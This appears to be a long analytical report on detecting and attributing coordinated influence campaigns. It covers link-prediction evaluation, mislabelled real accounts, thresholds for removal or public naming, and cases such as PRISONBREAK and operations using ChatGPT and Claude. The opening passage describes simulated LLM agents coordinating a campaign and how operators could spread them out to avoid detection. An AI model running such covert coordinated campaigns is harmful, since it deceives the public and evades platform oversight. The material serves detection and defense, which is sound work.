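Telling the agents who their teammates were had almost as much effect as letting them plan. Even agents with only a shared goal directed 82% of their reshares to teammates, compared with about 18% if they had picked accounts at random. This was probably because other campaign agents' posts best served their instructions. Their reshares and their wording were also much more alike than those of ordinary agents. An operator who gives every agent the same instructions may therefore create a dense group without asking for one.

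This is encouraging for detection but less so for telling operators apart. Agents that did not know their teammates still found each other, so agents from two operators with the same goal might too. The simulation had only one operator, so it did not test this. The network was also very small, and one account in five belonged to the campaign, which made the campaign's ties much easier to notice than they would be on a real platform.

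The agents were not told to avoid each other in any of the arrangements. An operator could tell them to, but the last row of the table suggests that their posts would then spread less. When the agents supported each other more, ordinary agents' reshares of their posts rose from 0.75 to 1.19 per post. Orlando and colleagues did not test how much of this reach a campaign would lose by keeping its agents apart.

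## Testing whether an inferred network is real

A grouping method will usually produce groups even on a platform with no hidden operators, so investigators need to know how often its answers are right. That depends on how common real links are in the data, as well as on the error rates from a published test. The same method can be almost always right about a terrorist cell, where many of the people are linked, but almost always wrong about a social media platform, where very few pairs of accounts share an operator.

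### The same error rates in a cell and on a platform

The detector applied earlier to pairs on the invented platform finds 90% of the true pairs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the false ones (its false-positive rate). It would do very well on the Hamburg cell, whose 12 members form 66 pairs, 23 of them tied in the data that Boudourides used. Hiding 30% of the ties leaves 16 visible, so the detector has to find the 7 hidden ones among the remaining 50 pairs.

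| | Hamburg cell | Invented platform |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pairs | 50 | 5.0 billion |
| True pairs | 7 | 4,900 |
| True pairs flagged | 6.3 | 4,410 |
| False pairs flagged | 0.04 | 5.0 million |
| Precision | 99% | 0.09% |

Odds make the reason easier to see:

odds that a flagged pair is true = odds before the test × recall / false-positive rate

The last part is 0.9/0.001 = 900 in both cases. In the cell, the odds start at 7 to 43 and rise to about 147 to 1. On the platform, they start at 1 to 1.02 million and rise to only about 1 to 1,100.

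As calculated earlier, half of the flagged pairs on the platform would be correct only if the false-positive rate were about 9 in ten million. The cell has only 43 false pairs, too few to establish such a low rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of false pairs would still have a 65% chance of making no mistakes there. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 9 in ten million, an investigator would have to test the detector on about 3.4 million unrelated pairs without a false alarm, and on more if many of the pairs have accounts in common.

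ROC-AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate. *Limitations and Alternatives for the Evaluation of Large-scale Link Prediction* (2016) points out that most of this curve is irrelevant when true pairs are very rare, because precision is unacceptably low along most of it. On the invented platform, precision can reach 50% only in the first millionth of the horizontal axis.

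The probabilities that a model reports can be just as misleading. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of true and false pairs correctly gives a pair a 99.9% chance of being true. The evidence has raised the odds from even to 999 to 1. If only about one in a million pairs on the platform is true, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.1%.

### Searching a shorter list

Screening accounts before comparing them, as in the earlier example, leaves 39,060 pairs, of which 3,960 share an operator. If the pair detector kept the same error rates on this shortlist, it would flag 3,564 true pairs and 35 false ones. Precision would be 99%, and the two steps together would find 73% of all the true pairs.

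The detector probably would not keep the same error rates on the shortlist. The innocent accounts there were selected because they look like an operator's accounts, so they may also look like each other. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the false pairs on the shortlist, precision would fall to 67%. The screening also doesn't miss accounts at random. It could miss every account of a careful operator who has only a few, and no later step would recover them.

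Yang and colleagues give figures for a co-authorship network of physicists. Their test data had 29,898 new links and 148.2 million pairs that stayed unlinked, or 4,955 unlinked pairs for every new link. Among pairs with a co-author in common, there were 1,196 new links and 214,616 unlinked pairs, or 179 to one. Searching only these pairs improves the odds by a factor of about 28. By these counts, it also misses 96% of the new links, keeping only 4%, though the paper also puts the share kept at 30%.

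### Keeping the answers out of the training data

A fair test starts by training the method on activity before a certain date and testing it on later activity. Many researchers hide random ties instead, which Yang and colleagues consider a last resort for networks with no later data. As in the Mafia meeting network, the other ties from the same event can make a hidden tie easy to guess. The score would then reflect how well the method completes an event partly included in its training data, and an investigator might mistake this for an ability to recognise the operator's next campaign.

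It also helps to report results by how much time has passed since the training data. When Yang and colleagues divided their test period into five parts, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from each part to the next, as they expected. ROC-AUC went up and down, so it did not show the decline.

The next step is to hold out whole campaigns. If the same campaign appears before and after the cutoff date, a model can score well by memorizing its hashtags and favourite websites. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) found that the activity of state-run operations clustered by campaign, with little overlap. This fits IOHunter's lower scores on countries whose campaigns it was not trained on. Campaigns run by the same operator should all be on the same side of the split.

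The test data also needs at least two operators, because with only one, a method that just detects suspicious accounts would appear to tell operators apart. Suppose a method puts every suspicious account into one group. With a single operator and no false alarms, all the pairs in that group would be correct. With four operators of 50 accounts each, the group would contain 19,900 pairs, of which 4,900 share an operator, so precision would be about 25%.

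### Comparing with people who really do act together

The third step is to include false pairs that are hard to reject, such as two activists in the same protest movement, two fans of the same singer, or two accounts that automatically repost the same news agency. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) gives online fandoms as an example of harmless coordination. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, precision fell sharply on the harder of two tasks because the classifier mistook legitimate communities for state operations. The researchers examined ten of the days the classifier most often got wrong and found that on three of them, a community was reacting to a specific event.

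Random false pairs rarely include such people, so a method can score well just by rejecting strangers with nothing in common. Suppose a method ranks true pairs above all false pairs except pairs of fans, which it cannot tell apart from true pairs. If pairs of fans make up 1% of the false pairs, its ROC-AUC is 0.995. On the invented platform, that 1% is 50 million pairs, and about 25 million would rank above a typical true pair.

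Yang and colleagues found the same problem in the physicists' network. They removed all the false pairs that shared a co-author, which are the hardest to reject, and the ROC-AUC of two methods changed by only 0.2%.

It is safer to report a separate result for each kind of false pair than to mix hard and easy pairs in arbitrary proportions, because the mix can change the score. A link prediction contest on Kaggle, a data science competition website, used a test set with roughly equal numbers of true and false pairs at each distance in the network. When Yang and colleagues sampled a Facebook network this way, one method's ROC-AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.99.

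The fourth step is to remove any data that reveals the label, like the incoming ties that identified the trolls in ALETHEIA's graphs. Such clues often come from how researchers collected the data. If the campaign accounts come from an archive of complete histories and the ordinary accounts come from a keyword search, post counts alone may separate them. One check is to train a model only on such details, such as the first and last dates in each account's record. If that model does well, the main result may come from recognising which dataset each account came from.

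### Scoring the cases that staff will read

The fifth step is to measure precision on the number of cases that staff can review. Suppose they can check 200 pairs a week on the invented platform and have two methods to choose from:

- Method A ranks every true pair above 99% of the false pairs but below the other 1%. Its ROC-AUC is 0.99, but the first 50 million pairs on its list are all false.
- Method B puts 80% of the true pairs at the very top and scatters the rest at random. Its ROC-AUC is only 0.90, but all of the first 200 pairs are true.

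The ranking of real methods also depends on the measure used to evaluate them. Bi, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistency among evaluation metrics in link prediction*, compared 25 algorithms on 340 networks and found that most pairs of measures ranked the algorithms substantially differently. *Progresses and Challenges in Link Prediction* (2021) reports that ROC-AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve rank two algorithms differently in about a third of comparisons. Researchers who choose a measure after seeing the results can therefore make a mediocre method appear to be the best.

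Bi and colleagues recommend reporting ROC-AUC together with a measure such as the area under the precision-recall curve. But if the task sets a sensible number of results, they consider precision at that number a good choice. They also prove that precision, recall and five similar measures all rank algorithms in the same order when the number of flagged pairs is fixed, since the algorithms can then differ only in how many of those pairs are true.

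The team should decide how many of the top-ranked pairs to check before running the test. On a network of Enron emails, Yang and colleagues found that a small change in this cut-off reversed the ranking of two methods. Kalyani and colleagues recommend checking the top of the list on test data in which false pairs outnumber true ones. Counting the operators in the first 200 pairs would also help, since one careless operator could supply them all.

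### Comparing with simple counting

The last step is to run a simple baseline, such as common neighbours or a count of rare shared links, on the same pairs. Otherwise, researchers may credit an elaborate model with results that counting would have produced.

Menand and Seshadhri (2024), in *Link prediction using low-dimensional node embeddings*, made such a comparison for embedding methods, which turn each node of a network into a list of numbers. They ranked the candidates for each node separately. This resembles the position of an investigator who has one known account and wants to find the others. Their score for node i is

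t(i) / min(k, d(i))

where t(i) is the number of true partners among the top k candidates and d(i) is the number of true partners that i has. If an account has 49 partners and three are in its top ten, it scores 3/10 = 0.3. An account with only four partners, three of them in the top ten, scores 3/4 = 0.75.

The table shows some of the results on a widely used network of scientific collaborations. The last four methods use embeddings.

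| Method | ROC-AUC | Average score for the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Adamic-Adar | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| HOP-Rec | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| BoostNE | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| HPE | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| NetMF | 0.86 | 0.02 |

All four embedding methods beat Adamic-Adar on ROC-AUC. But three of them almost never ranked a true partner in a node's top ten, and the fourth did so only as often as Adamic-Adar.

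Menand and Seshadhri trace the problem to the dot product, which ALETHEIA also uses to score pairs. They call a pair of nodes significant if, for each node, the pair's dot product is at least a fixed share of the sum of the absolute values of all that node's dot products. They prove that if the number of significant pairs grows in proportion to the number of nodes, the list of numbers representing each node must grow almost as fast. Researchers typically use about 128 numbers per node, even for networks with millions of nodes.

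An earlier result by Seshadhri and other colleagues held that short lists of numbers cannot represent networks with many triangles among nodes with few ties. *Node Embeddings and Exact Low-Rank Representations of Complex Networks* (2020) proved that this limitation came from the model they had used and does not apply to short lists in general. The 2024 theorem is also limited, since it covers only dot products.

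The theorem matters less for finding a few large operators. On the invented platform, a model could give the first operator's accounts the list (1, 0, 0, 0), the second's (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, and give every other account (0, 0, 0, 0). The dot product would then be 1 for two accounts with the same operator and 0 for every other pair. But if thousands of operators ran two or three accounts each, the lists would have to be much longer.

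### What takedown lists leave out

Even a well-designed test depends on labels, and most labels come from lists of accounts that platforms have removed. These lists contain only the accounts that platforms already knew how to find. Suppose a campaign has 1,000 accounts, half of which copy their posts while the other half paraphrase. If the platform catches 90% of the copiers and 10% of the paraphrasers, its list will have 450 copiers and 50 paraphrasers. A new detector that catches every copier and no paraphrasers will have 90% recall on the list, but its true recall is 50%.

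A correct detection can also count as a false positive if the takedowns missed the account. *Still Out There* (2019) concluded that accounts like those of the Russian trolls were very likely still active on Twitter after the takedowns.

The labelled data can also make campaign accounts seem much more common than they are. *Identifying Coordinated Accounts on Social Media through Hidden Influence and Group Behaviours* (2020) used 312 Russian accounts from a list the US Congress published and 1,713 normal accounts. Campaign accounts made up 15% of this data, compared with 0.2% on the invented platform.

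When researchers have no list of known campaign accounts, they often check whether the platform later suspended the accounts they flagged. The survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) lists 13 works that use suspensions in some way. But a platform may suspend an account for ordinary spam or abuse, so a suspension is weak evidence of a hidden operator. The survey also warns against using bot scores, which estimate how automated an account is. Some bots are openly labeled as bots, and many trolls are people typing by hand.

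Platforms mostly look for campaigns on their own services. *Disambiguating Disinformation* (2022) notes that in February 2021 Facebook announced the removal of networks from Thailand, Iran, Morocco and Russia, while Twitter released data on campaigns from Iran, Armenia and Russia. Separate lists like these do not show which Facebook accounts shared an operator with which Twitter accounts. *Towards Detecting Inauthentic Coordination in Twitter Likes Data* (2023) considers it infeasible to build a labelled dataset of likes that even approximates the truth, and suggests labelling groups of users as suspicious instead.

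Planted campaigns and seized records, such as the South Korean agents' laptops, avoid some of these problems. Investigators can also mix flagged accounts with random ones and ask reviewers to judge them without knowing which were flagged. If the reviewers agree with 80 of 100 flags, the true rate of agreement is probably between about 71% and 87%. But the reviewers can be wrong too, especially if they see only public posts.

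### Real people on the lists

In October 2017 Twitter suspended the account of Robert Delaware, an American, and reported it to Congress as evidence of Russian interference. A House committee then published it in a list of 2,754 accounts. When journalists asked about the error, Twitter said it was confident in its methodology. Vice's *Twitter Re-Activated an Account* reports that Twitter restored the account after their story appeared and told Delaware it had mistakenly labelled him a spammer. This is only one known mistake among 2,754 accounts, but Twitter would not say whether there were others. Reddit faced a similar complaint in 2018 about its list of 944 suspicious accounts. Global Voices' *In the fight against pro-Kremlin bots, tech companies are suspending regular users* (2018) quotes a user who had three accounts on the list and said they just happened to be from Russia.

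The dispute over Hamilton 68 concerns the whole list of 600 Twitter accounts that this online dashboard tracked. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American research group, launched it in August 2017. The dashboard showed the hashtags, topics and links that the accounts were promoting, and described the accounts as linked to Russian influence efforts. The analysts started from three groups: openly pro-Russian users, users who spread disinformation in step with Russian state media, and apparent bots. They then selected accounts that interacted heavily with these groups or resembled their members. Some of the techniques came from earlier studies of Islamic State supporters. These methods measured interaction and similarity, neither of which shows who runs an account.

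The Alliance estimated that the list was at least 98% accurate, so up to 12 accounts might not belong on it. But an account could belong on the list even if its owner was a real person who unknowingly promoted Russian themes. Journalists and politicians often overlooked this and described the accounts as Russian bots.

The Twitter Files article *Move Over, Jayson Blair* (January 2023) published extracts from internal Twitter emails. Twitter's staff had used the dashboard's data requests to reconstruct its list of accounts, and concluded that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". The article named several real people on the list, including a Chicago lawyer who had written a book about the US Constitution. It called the dashboard a scam and said that most of the accounts belonged to ordinary Americans, Canadians and Britons. It also acknowledged that a third party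 had searched the emails and might have left material out.

The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Fact Sheet* replies that the group never said all the accounts were bots or Russian, that it expected to find real Americans among them, and that it repeatedly corrected journalists. It adds that some of the people named had contributed to RT, the Russian state broadcaster, or worked for outlets that Russian state media often reposted. It also says the team never shared the names in a way that could have harmed anyone.

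The two sides agree that the list included real people who were not working for Russia. The Alliance had disclosed this from the start, but it also said the dashboard "tracks Russian influence operations on Twitter", which made the misunderstanding likely. The Alliance's original methodology says the team manually reviewed the final list, but its fact sheet says the Alliance did not individually review or verify every account. Outsiders could not test the 98% figure because the list was secret.

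An unexpected outage can help check a claim about hidden accounts. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex, and many people said that Russian bots had vanished from their replies. Facciani's *The Russian Bots Didn’t Disappear. So Why Did the Internet Feel Nicer?* (2026) explains that a popular chart of the drop in automated traffic mostly showed web crawlers, which index pages for search engines. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* examined claims about several political movements in Europe and the United States and found no notable decline. A sound test needs a list of suspected accounts drawn up before the outage and a similar group of ordinary accounts for comparison.

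### How certain to be before acting

How much precision an investigator needs depends on what happens next. If acting on a correct flag brings a benefit B and acting on a wrong one does harm C, acting is worthwhile when the probability that the flag is correct exceeds

C / (B + C)

The harms in this table are only illustrations.

| Use | Harm of a wrong flag, compared with the benefit of a correct one | Probability needed |
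|---|---|---|
| Giving an analyst a lead | One twentieth | 5% |
| Removing an account | 19 times | 95% |
| Naming an account in public | 999 times | 99.9% |

A wrong lead mostly just wastes some of an analyst's time, so a rough cut-off is acceptable for finding leads. *Socio-Linguistic Characteristics of Coordinated Inauthentic Accounts* (2023) treats accounts as coordinated if their similarity is in the top 0.5% by one measure or above 0.99 by another, and calls the second cut-off arbitrary. Such cut-offs are reasonable for studying groups but not enough to justify punishing anyone. *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation* (2020) says that people must ultimately inspect the groups its method finds.

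Removing an account can silence a real person. At 95% precision, a platform that removed 200,000 accounts would remove 10,000 of them by mistake. It can reduce the harm by explaining its decisions, offering a quick appeal, and trying milder measures first, such as asking the owner to confirm a phone number.

A platform may not need to remove every account in a network. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) simulated removals among 178 coordinated accounts that had made 237 reposts of misleading posts. Removing the nine most active accounts eliminated 18.6% of these reposts and all the coordinated support for five of the 12 misleading posts. Removing 30 accounts eliminated 37.1% of the reposts but did not end coordinated support for any more posts. The platform would first have to know which posts were misleading, but it could then check nine accounts much more carefully than 178.

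A public accusation needs the most certainty because a correction may never reach everyone who saw it. A longer list of names is also more likely to contain an error. If each of 50 names has an independent 99% chance of being right, there is a 39% chance that at least one is wrong. The Alliance for Securing Democracy considered 98% accuracy good enough to describe its 600 accounts as a group, but cited the remaining 2% as one reason for not naming them.

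Claims about groups of accounts can also mislead, because they depend on the classifier's error rates. In November 2026, WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* reported a company's finding that, at times during the race for governor of Georgia, as many as one in four replies on X came from accounts the company classified as inauthentic. If such a classifier caught 90% of fake replies and wrongly flagged 5% of real ones, a result of 25% would mean that about 24% of replies were fake. If it wrongly flagged 20% of real replies instead, the true share would be about 7%.

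Accusations can also affect people who were not accused. Even if X was right about all 200 accounts in the suspected Chinese bot farm that posted about American AI, readers might wrongly conclude that the many real residents who oppose data centres were fake too.

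## From a group of accounts to a named operator

An account graph contains only accounts, so an operator's name has to come from a record that connects an account to something outside the graph, such as a phone, a bank card, a web server or an employee.

Grouping the accounts makes a payment record much more useful. If one operator runs all 50 accounts in a group, a payment that identifies who controls one of them identifies who controls them all. But if the group actually combines 25 accounts from each of two operators, investigators who rely on that payment will attribute 25 accounts to the wrong operator.

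### Four claims that need different evidence

Saying that someone is "behind" a campaign can mean several things:

- Coordination: the accounts act together.
- Common control: the same operator runs them.
- Organisation: the operator is a particular company, agency or movement.
- Sponsor: a particular client or government ordered or paid for the work.

Proving one of these claims does not prove the next. Activists can coordinate without sharing an operator, and an advertising agency can run accounts for a client it never names. The table lists the main kinds of evidence, ordered roughly by how much an investigator can establish with them.

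| Evidence | Furthest claim it usually supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Matching posts, links and posting times | Coordination | Fans and activists also act together |
| Sign-up and device logs | Common control | Unrelated customers may buy accounts from the same farm |
| Domain registrations and web hosting | Common control, or the organisation if the owner gave a real name | Unrelated websites often share a host |
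| Payments | Organisation, or the sponsor if investigators can trace the money back | Money may pass through intermediaries |
| Prompts and files sent to AI companies | Organisation, sometimes the sponsor | Staff may exaggerate or lie |
| Leaked internal documents | Sponsor | Someone may have forged or selected them |
| Seized servers and searched accounts | Sponsor | The sponsor may never have put anything in writing |

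Investigators still need the graph when they have the records at the bottom of the table, because a leaked contract might name a sponsor without listing the accounts the sponsor paid for.

### PRISONBREAK: a probable sponsor but no organisation

In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) investigated PRISONBREAK, a network of X accounts that posed as Iranians and called for a revolt during Israel's war with Iran in June 2025. The team, most of whom work at Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, had to rely almost entirely on public evidence.

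Linvill and his colleagues at Clemson found the first 37 accounts, which posted at the same hours, used X's website instead of its phone apps, and shared identical strings of hashtags. Their profile pictures were stolen or did not identify anyone. The accounts were created in 2023, but almost all posted nothing until January 2025. Citizen Lab's list grew to 53 accounts, many of which also reposted each other, so both interaction ties and co-action ties supported the grouping.

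About half of the accounts were registered with email addresses at the same obscure domain. The researchers could see only part of each address and could not identify the domain. Of the 53 accounts on the published list, 23 joined X in August 2023. A farm that sold accounts to several customers could have produced both patterns, but that would not explain why the accounts later posted the same material during the same working day. Fittarelli and colleagues are highly confident that the network was coordinated and inauthentic, and believe that a professional team almost certainly ran it.

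To assess who that team worked for, they used analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the possible culprits, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and looks for the culprit with the fewest inconsistencies. Evidence that fits every culprit doesn't help distinguish between them. For example, the network's working day ran from about 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. in a time zone that includes Israel but also much of the Middle East and Eastern Europe. This counted against the United States but could not single out Israel.

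| Who ran PRISONBREAK | Stated likelihood | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The Israeli government, directly or through a contractor | High | All the evidence fits, especially the timing of posts around Israeli air strikes |
| An agency of the US government | Medium-high | It had the skills and might have known about the strikes, but the working hours and the promotion of a pro-Israeli account fit poorly |
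| Another government | Low | It would probably not have known about the strikes in advance |

The most important clue was an AI-generated video of an explosion at the entrance to Evin Prison in Tehran. Israel bombed the prison on 23 June between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m., and a PRISONBREAK account posted the video at 12:05 p.m. The network then urged people to go to the prison and free the inmates. It also posted a second, professionally edited video within an hour of the last strike.

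The researchers infer that the operators knew about the attack beforehand. This is plausible, but the first video appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, and a video generator can make a short clip in minutes. The researchers accept that a professional group could have worked that quickly without advance notice, but think this less likely. They also count the Israeli foreign minister's repost of the video as evidence against American responsibility. That evidence seems weak, since the video fooled several news organisations and may have fooled the minister too.

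The likelihood labels seem to describe how well each of the three explanations fits the evidence. They are not ordinary probabilities, because "high" and "medium-high" cannot both mean more likely than not if the explanations exclude each other. The researchers say they cannot conclusively attribute the network without account data that outsiders cannot obtain. Without that data, they can name a probable sponsor but cannot tell whether an Israeli agency or a contractor ran the accounts.

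They also examined @TelAviv_Tehran, an account with an openly AI-generated presenter, and concluded with medium confidence that it coordinated with PRISONBREAK. Of the 83 accounts they could inspect that had reposted one of its posts, 70 looked like accounts that sell engagement, and all 70 had also promoted PRISONBREAK. But two unrelated customers of the same seller would produce the same overlap. @TelAviv_Tehran also posted its own AI-generated video of the burning prison four minutes after PRISONBREAK posted its video of the explosion, which is stronger evidence of coordination.

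### The 968 accounts in the Russian bot farm

Governments can obtain evidence that Citizen Lab could not. In July 2024, the US Department of Justice announced the seizure of two domain names and the search of 968 X accounts (*Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners*, 2024). The accounts belonged to a bot farm that used AI to invent people, many of them supposedly American, and then promoted messages supporting Russian government aims. According to the department, the state broadcaster RT developed the bot farm and the FSB, Russia's security service, operated it.

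Matching posts might have shown that many of these accounts belonged together, but not that one organisation built the software and another ran it. A search warrant can give investigators private messages, registration details and connection records. Whoever controls a domain can also receive email sent to it, which helps if an operator registered accounts with addresses there.

The FBI gave its reasons in affidavits, sworn statements used to ask a judge to authorise a search or seizure. It had to submit these before the search, so it must already have had other evidence against RT and the FSB. The judge needs to find only probable cause, a much lower standard than for a criminal conviction, and the accused cannot reply at that stage. However, the department published the affidavits, so outsiders can examine the FBI's reasoning.

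### How prompts connect accounts and clients

An AI company can sometimes connect posts that have nothing visible in common. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that wrote short English comments posted on X and long Spanish articles published on Latin American news sites. An account graph would probably not have connected the two, because they differed in language, length and platform. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said the company could not have made the connection without seeing how the users worked with its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025). Some of the news sites also linked the articles' named author to a Chinese company, which was a public clue to the organisation involved.

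Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a larger network of about 70 fake local news sites, each with a matching X account. More than 250 other fake accounts commented on their material. The operators used Claude to write at least some of the network's 8,913 articles and to rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences.

Public evidence was enough to show that the sites were coordinated. On 11 September 2025 they published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The operators had also registered the domains from France within a ten-week period and served all the sites from a single software installation. Anthropic used this shared installation to tie the sites to one Claude account, which it traced to LKM Company, a French digital advertising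 agency.

The client's identity is much less certain. The network published 318 articles about the DRC, most of them supportive of the country's government, and Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict. But Anthropic could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that a government directed the work. The DRC articles are only 3.6% of the total, so a client interested in the DRC would explain a small part of the network's output.

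In another case the prompts contained information about the client. One user gave Claude a persona called "Deadshot" and a file of standing instructions to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and this mission was the same in hundreds of sessions. The user ran around 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. They also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech should mention the United Arab Emirates.

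On 4 June 2026, accounts in this campaign posted nearly identical graphics under the hashtag #SudanIslamists. A co-action graph could easily have grouped these accounts but not identified the client, which the operator had deliberately kept out of the material. The instruction file listed senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work. Anthropic attributes the operation with high confidence to UAE government officials.

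The file is strong evidence, but its intended recipient may not be a client, since a contractor might prepare work for officials it hopes to impress. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony or the user's files on politicians and journalists reached their intended audiences. It does not publish the full prompts, so outsiders cannot judge how much of its confidence depends on this file.

### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

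In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that relied on apparently independent people and institutions. OpenAI named the Russian one "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines".

The Dark Clark operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unidentified superior about the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on India's relations with Latin America. Lautman (2026) explains in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the operators hired researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work under the invented name Mia Clark. The centre published more than 60 articles, many with original research. The Latin American staff apparently did their research in good faith, without knowing that they worked for Russians, according to Antoniuk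 (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

The operators also reported that they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) confirms that a Peruvian outlet covered one such event. A Polish news report about it prompted a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5 of the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. No operation OpenAI had previously disrupted had reached that level.

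A graph of public accounts would have shown very little of this. The instructions to the schools went by email. The journalists and the politician who reacted controlled their own accounts, and the centre's researchers presumably did too. If the researchers followed each other and shared the centre's articles, a coordination detector might have flagged them. The detector would have been correct that they worked together, but a platform that removed them would have punished people the operators had deceived.

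The hidden relationship was employment, so even a perfect list of common-operator ties would have left it out. Node discovery would not have helped much either, because it looks for people who act together for no apparent reason, and these researchers had an obvious reason in their shared employer, the centre.

OpenAI saw that the operators wrote mostly in Russian and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. It also found possible links to Politology, an organisation that grew out of the influence network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. The operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner. They also claimed credit for a false story that President Javier Milei of Argentina had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and for graffiti against him in Buenos Aires, both of which others had already linked to Politology.

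However, the same operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. They may have belonged to Politology, or they may have claimed its achievements as their own to impress their superior. Lautman reports that OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was responsible for both.

The Bogus Bylines operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. They placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They also posted comments in English and Persian, but these attracted little attention.

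An investigator could try to find such authors by drawing a tie between any two who write for the same outlet. Four of the fake journalists wrote for Middle East Monitor, a British website, so the graph would have six ties between them. But if the site also had 100 genuine contributors, it would account for 5,356 ties, and only about one in 900 would join two of the fake authors.

The prompts showed that one operation had worked on all seven identities, but not which organisation was behind it. OpenAI said only that the activity looked like the work of a commercial company that runs campaigns for hire.

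### Invoices and leaked documents

Another investigation, All Eyes On Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026), describes two invoices, one for each AI service, with a Western name and the address of a flat in central Madrid. The investigators connected the invoices to one of Politology's key figures in the Central African Republic. Invoices can connect a person to a subscription, but they do not show what that person wrote. Lautman notes that the investigation did not connect these subscriptions to Dark Clark.

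Leaked internal papers provide evidence about the sponsor. iStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026) describes a draft strategy that repeatedly mentions help from the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The help was to include placing Russian agents of influence in the leadership of the UN mission in the Central African Republic. The draft suggests a close relationship with the SVR, but it does not prove that the help arrived.

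A tip from All Eyes On Wagner also led Anthropic to a Russian-speaking Claude user in Bangui, the country's capital. The user produced daily material for a radio station and contracts requiring staff to be loyal to Russia. Anthropic concluded that this person was Politology's local media coordinator, and the outside investigators independently confirmed the identities of those involved. Social media data would have been a poor starting point because the main outlet was an FM station.

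### What one company cannot see

Each AI company sees only its own users, and operators often use several services. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian campaign that also made videos with other companies' tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links "A2Z", an actor OpenAI already knew, to an operation that Anthropic had exposed. Sharing tips reduces the problem. OpenAI warned Anthropic about a banned user who kept coming back, which led Anthropic to a campaign that wrote political posts for fake Kenyan accounts in batches of 50.

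When operators run an openly available model themselves, their computers may still hold the prompts, but investigators would need a seizure, a hack or a leak to read them.

A company that can read every prompt may still not know where the text went. Anthropic traced 29 Claude accounts to one person in Bangladesh who produced at least 300 false news stories for video. It found matching videos on several social media channels but could not identify all the channels that had published them. The prompts were good evidence of who made the material, but an account graph would have been more useful for finding who distributed it.

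Outsiders can usually check only part of a company's case. For the fake news sites, Anthropic published sample domains and the identifier of the shared deployment. Other researchers can use these to check when the domains were registered, whether the sites were connected and whether their articles matched, but not whether the Claude account belonged to LKM Company.

### When someone plants the clues

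An operator can also leave clues that point to someone else, for example by working another country's office hours or naming that country's officials in a prompt. To weigh a clue, an analyst can use the same odds calculation as for flagged pairs, replacing the false-positive rate with the chance that the clue would appear if someone other than the suspect were responsible.

Suppose an agency has a 20% chance of being responsible, or odds of 1 to 4, and a clue would appear in 90% of its operations but only 1% of other operators'. Finding the clue multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.01 = 90, which raises the probability to about 96%.

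Now suppose that 10% of other operators would plant this clue to frame the agency. The probability of seeing it when someone else is responsible rises from 1% to about 11%. The clue then multiplies the odds that the agency is responsible by only 8, which brings the probability to about 67%. However distinctive the clue is, it can't multiply the odds by more than 10, because one in ten of the other operators would plant it.

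Several clues of the same kind may be little better evidence than one. An operator can write prompts in another country's language, mention its officials and keep its working hours, so all three clues may come from one deception. A bank record or leaked document from a separate source is stronger evidence, because the operator would have had to falsify that too.
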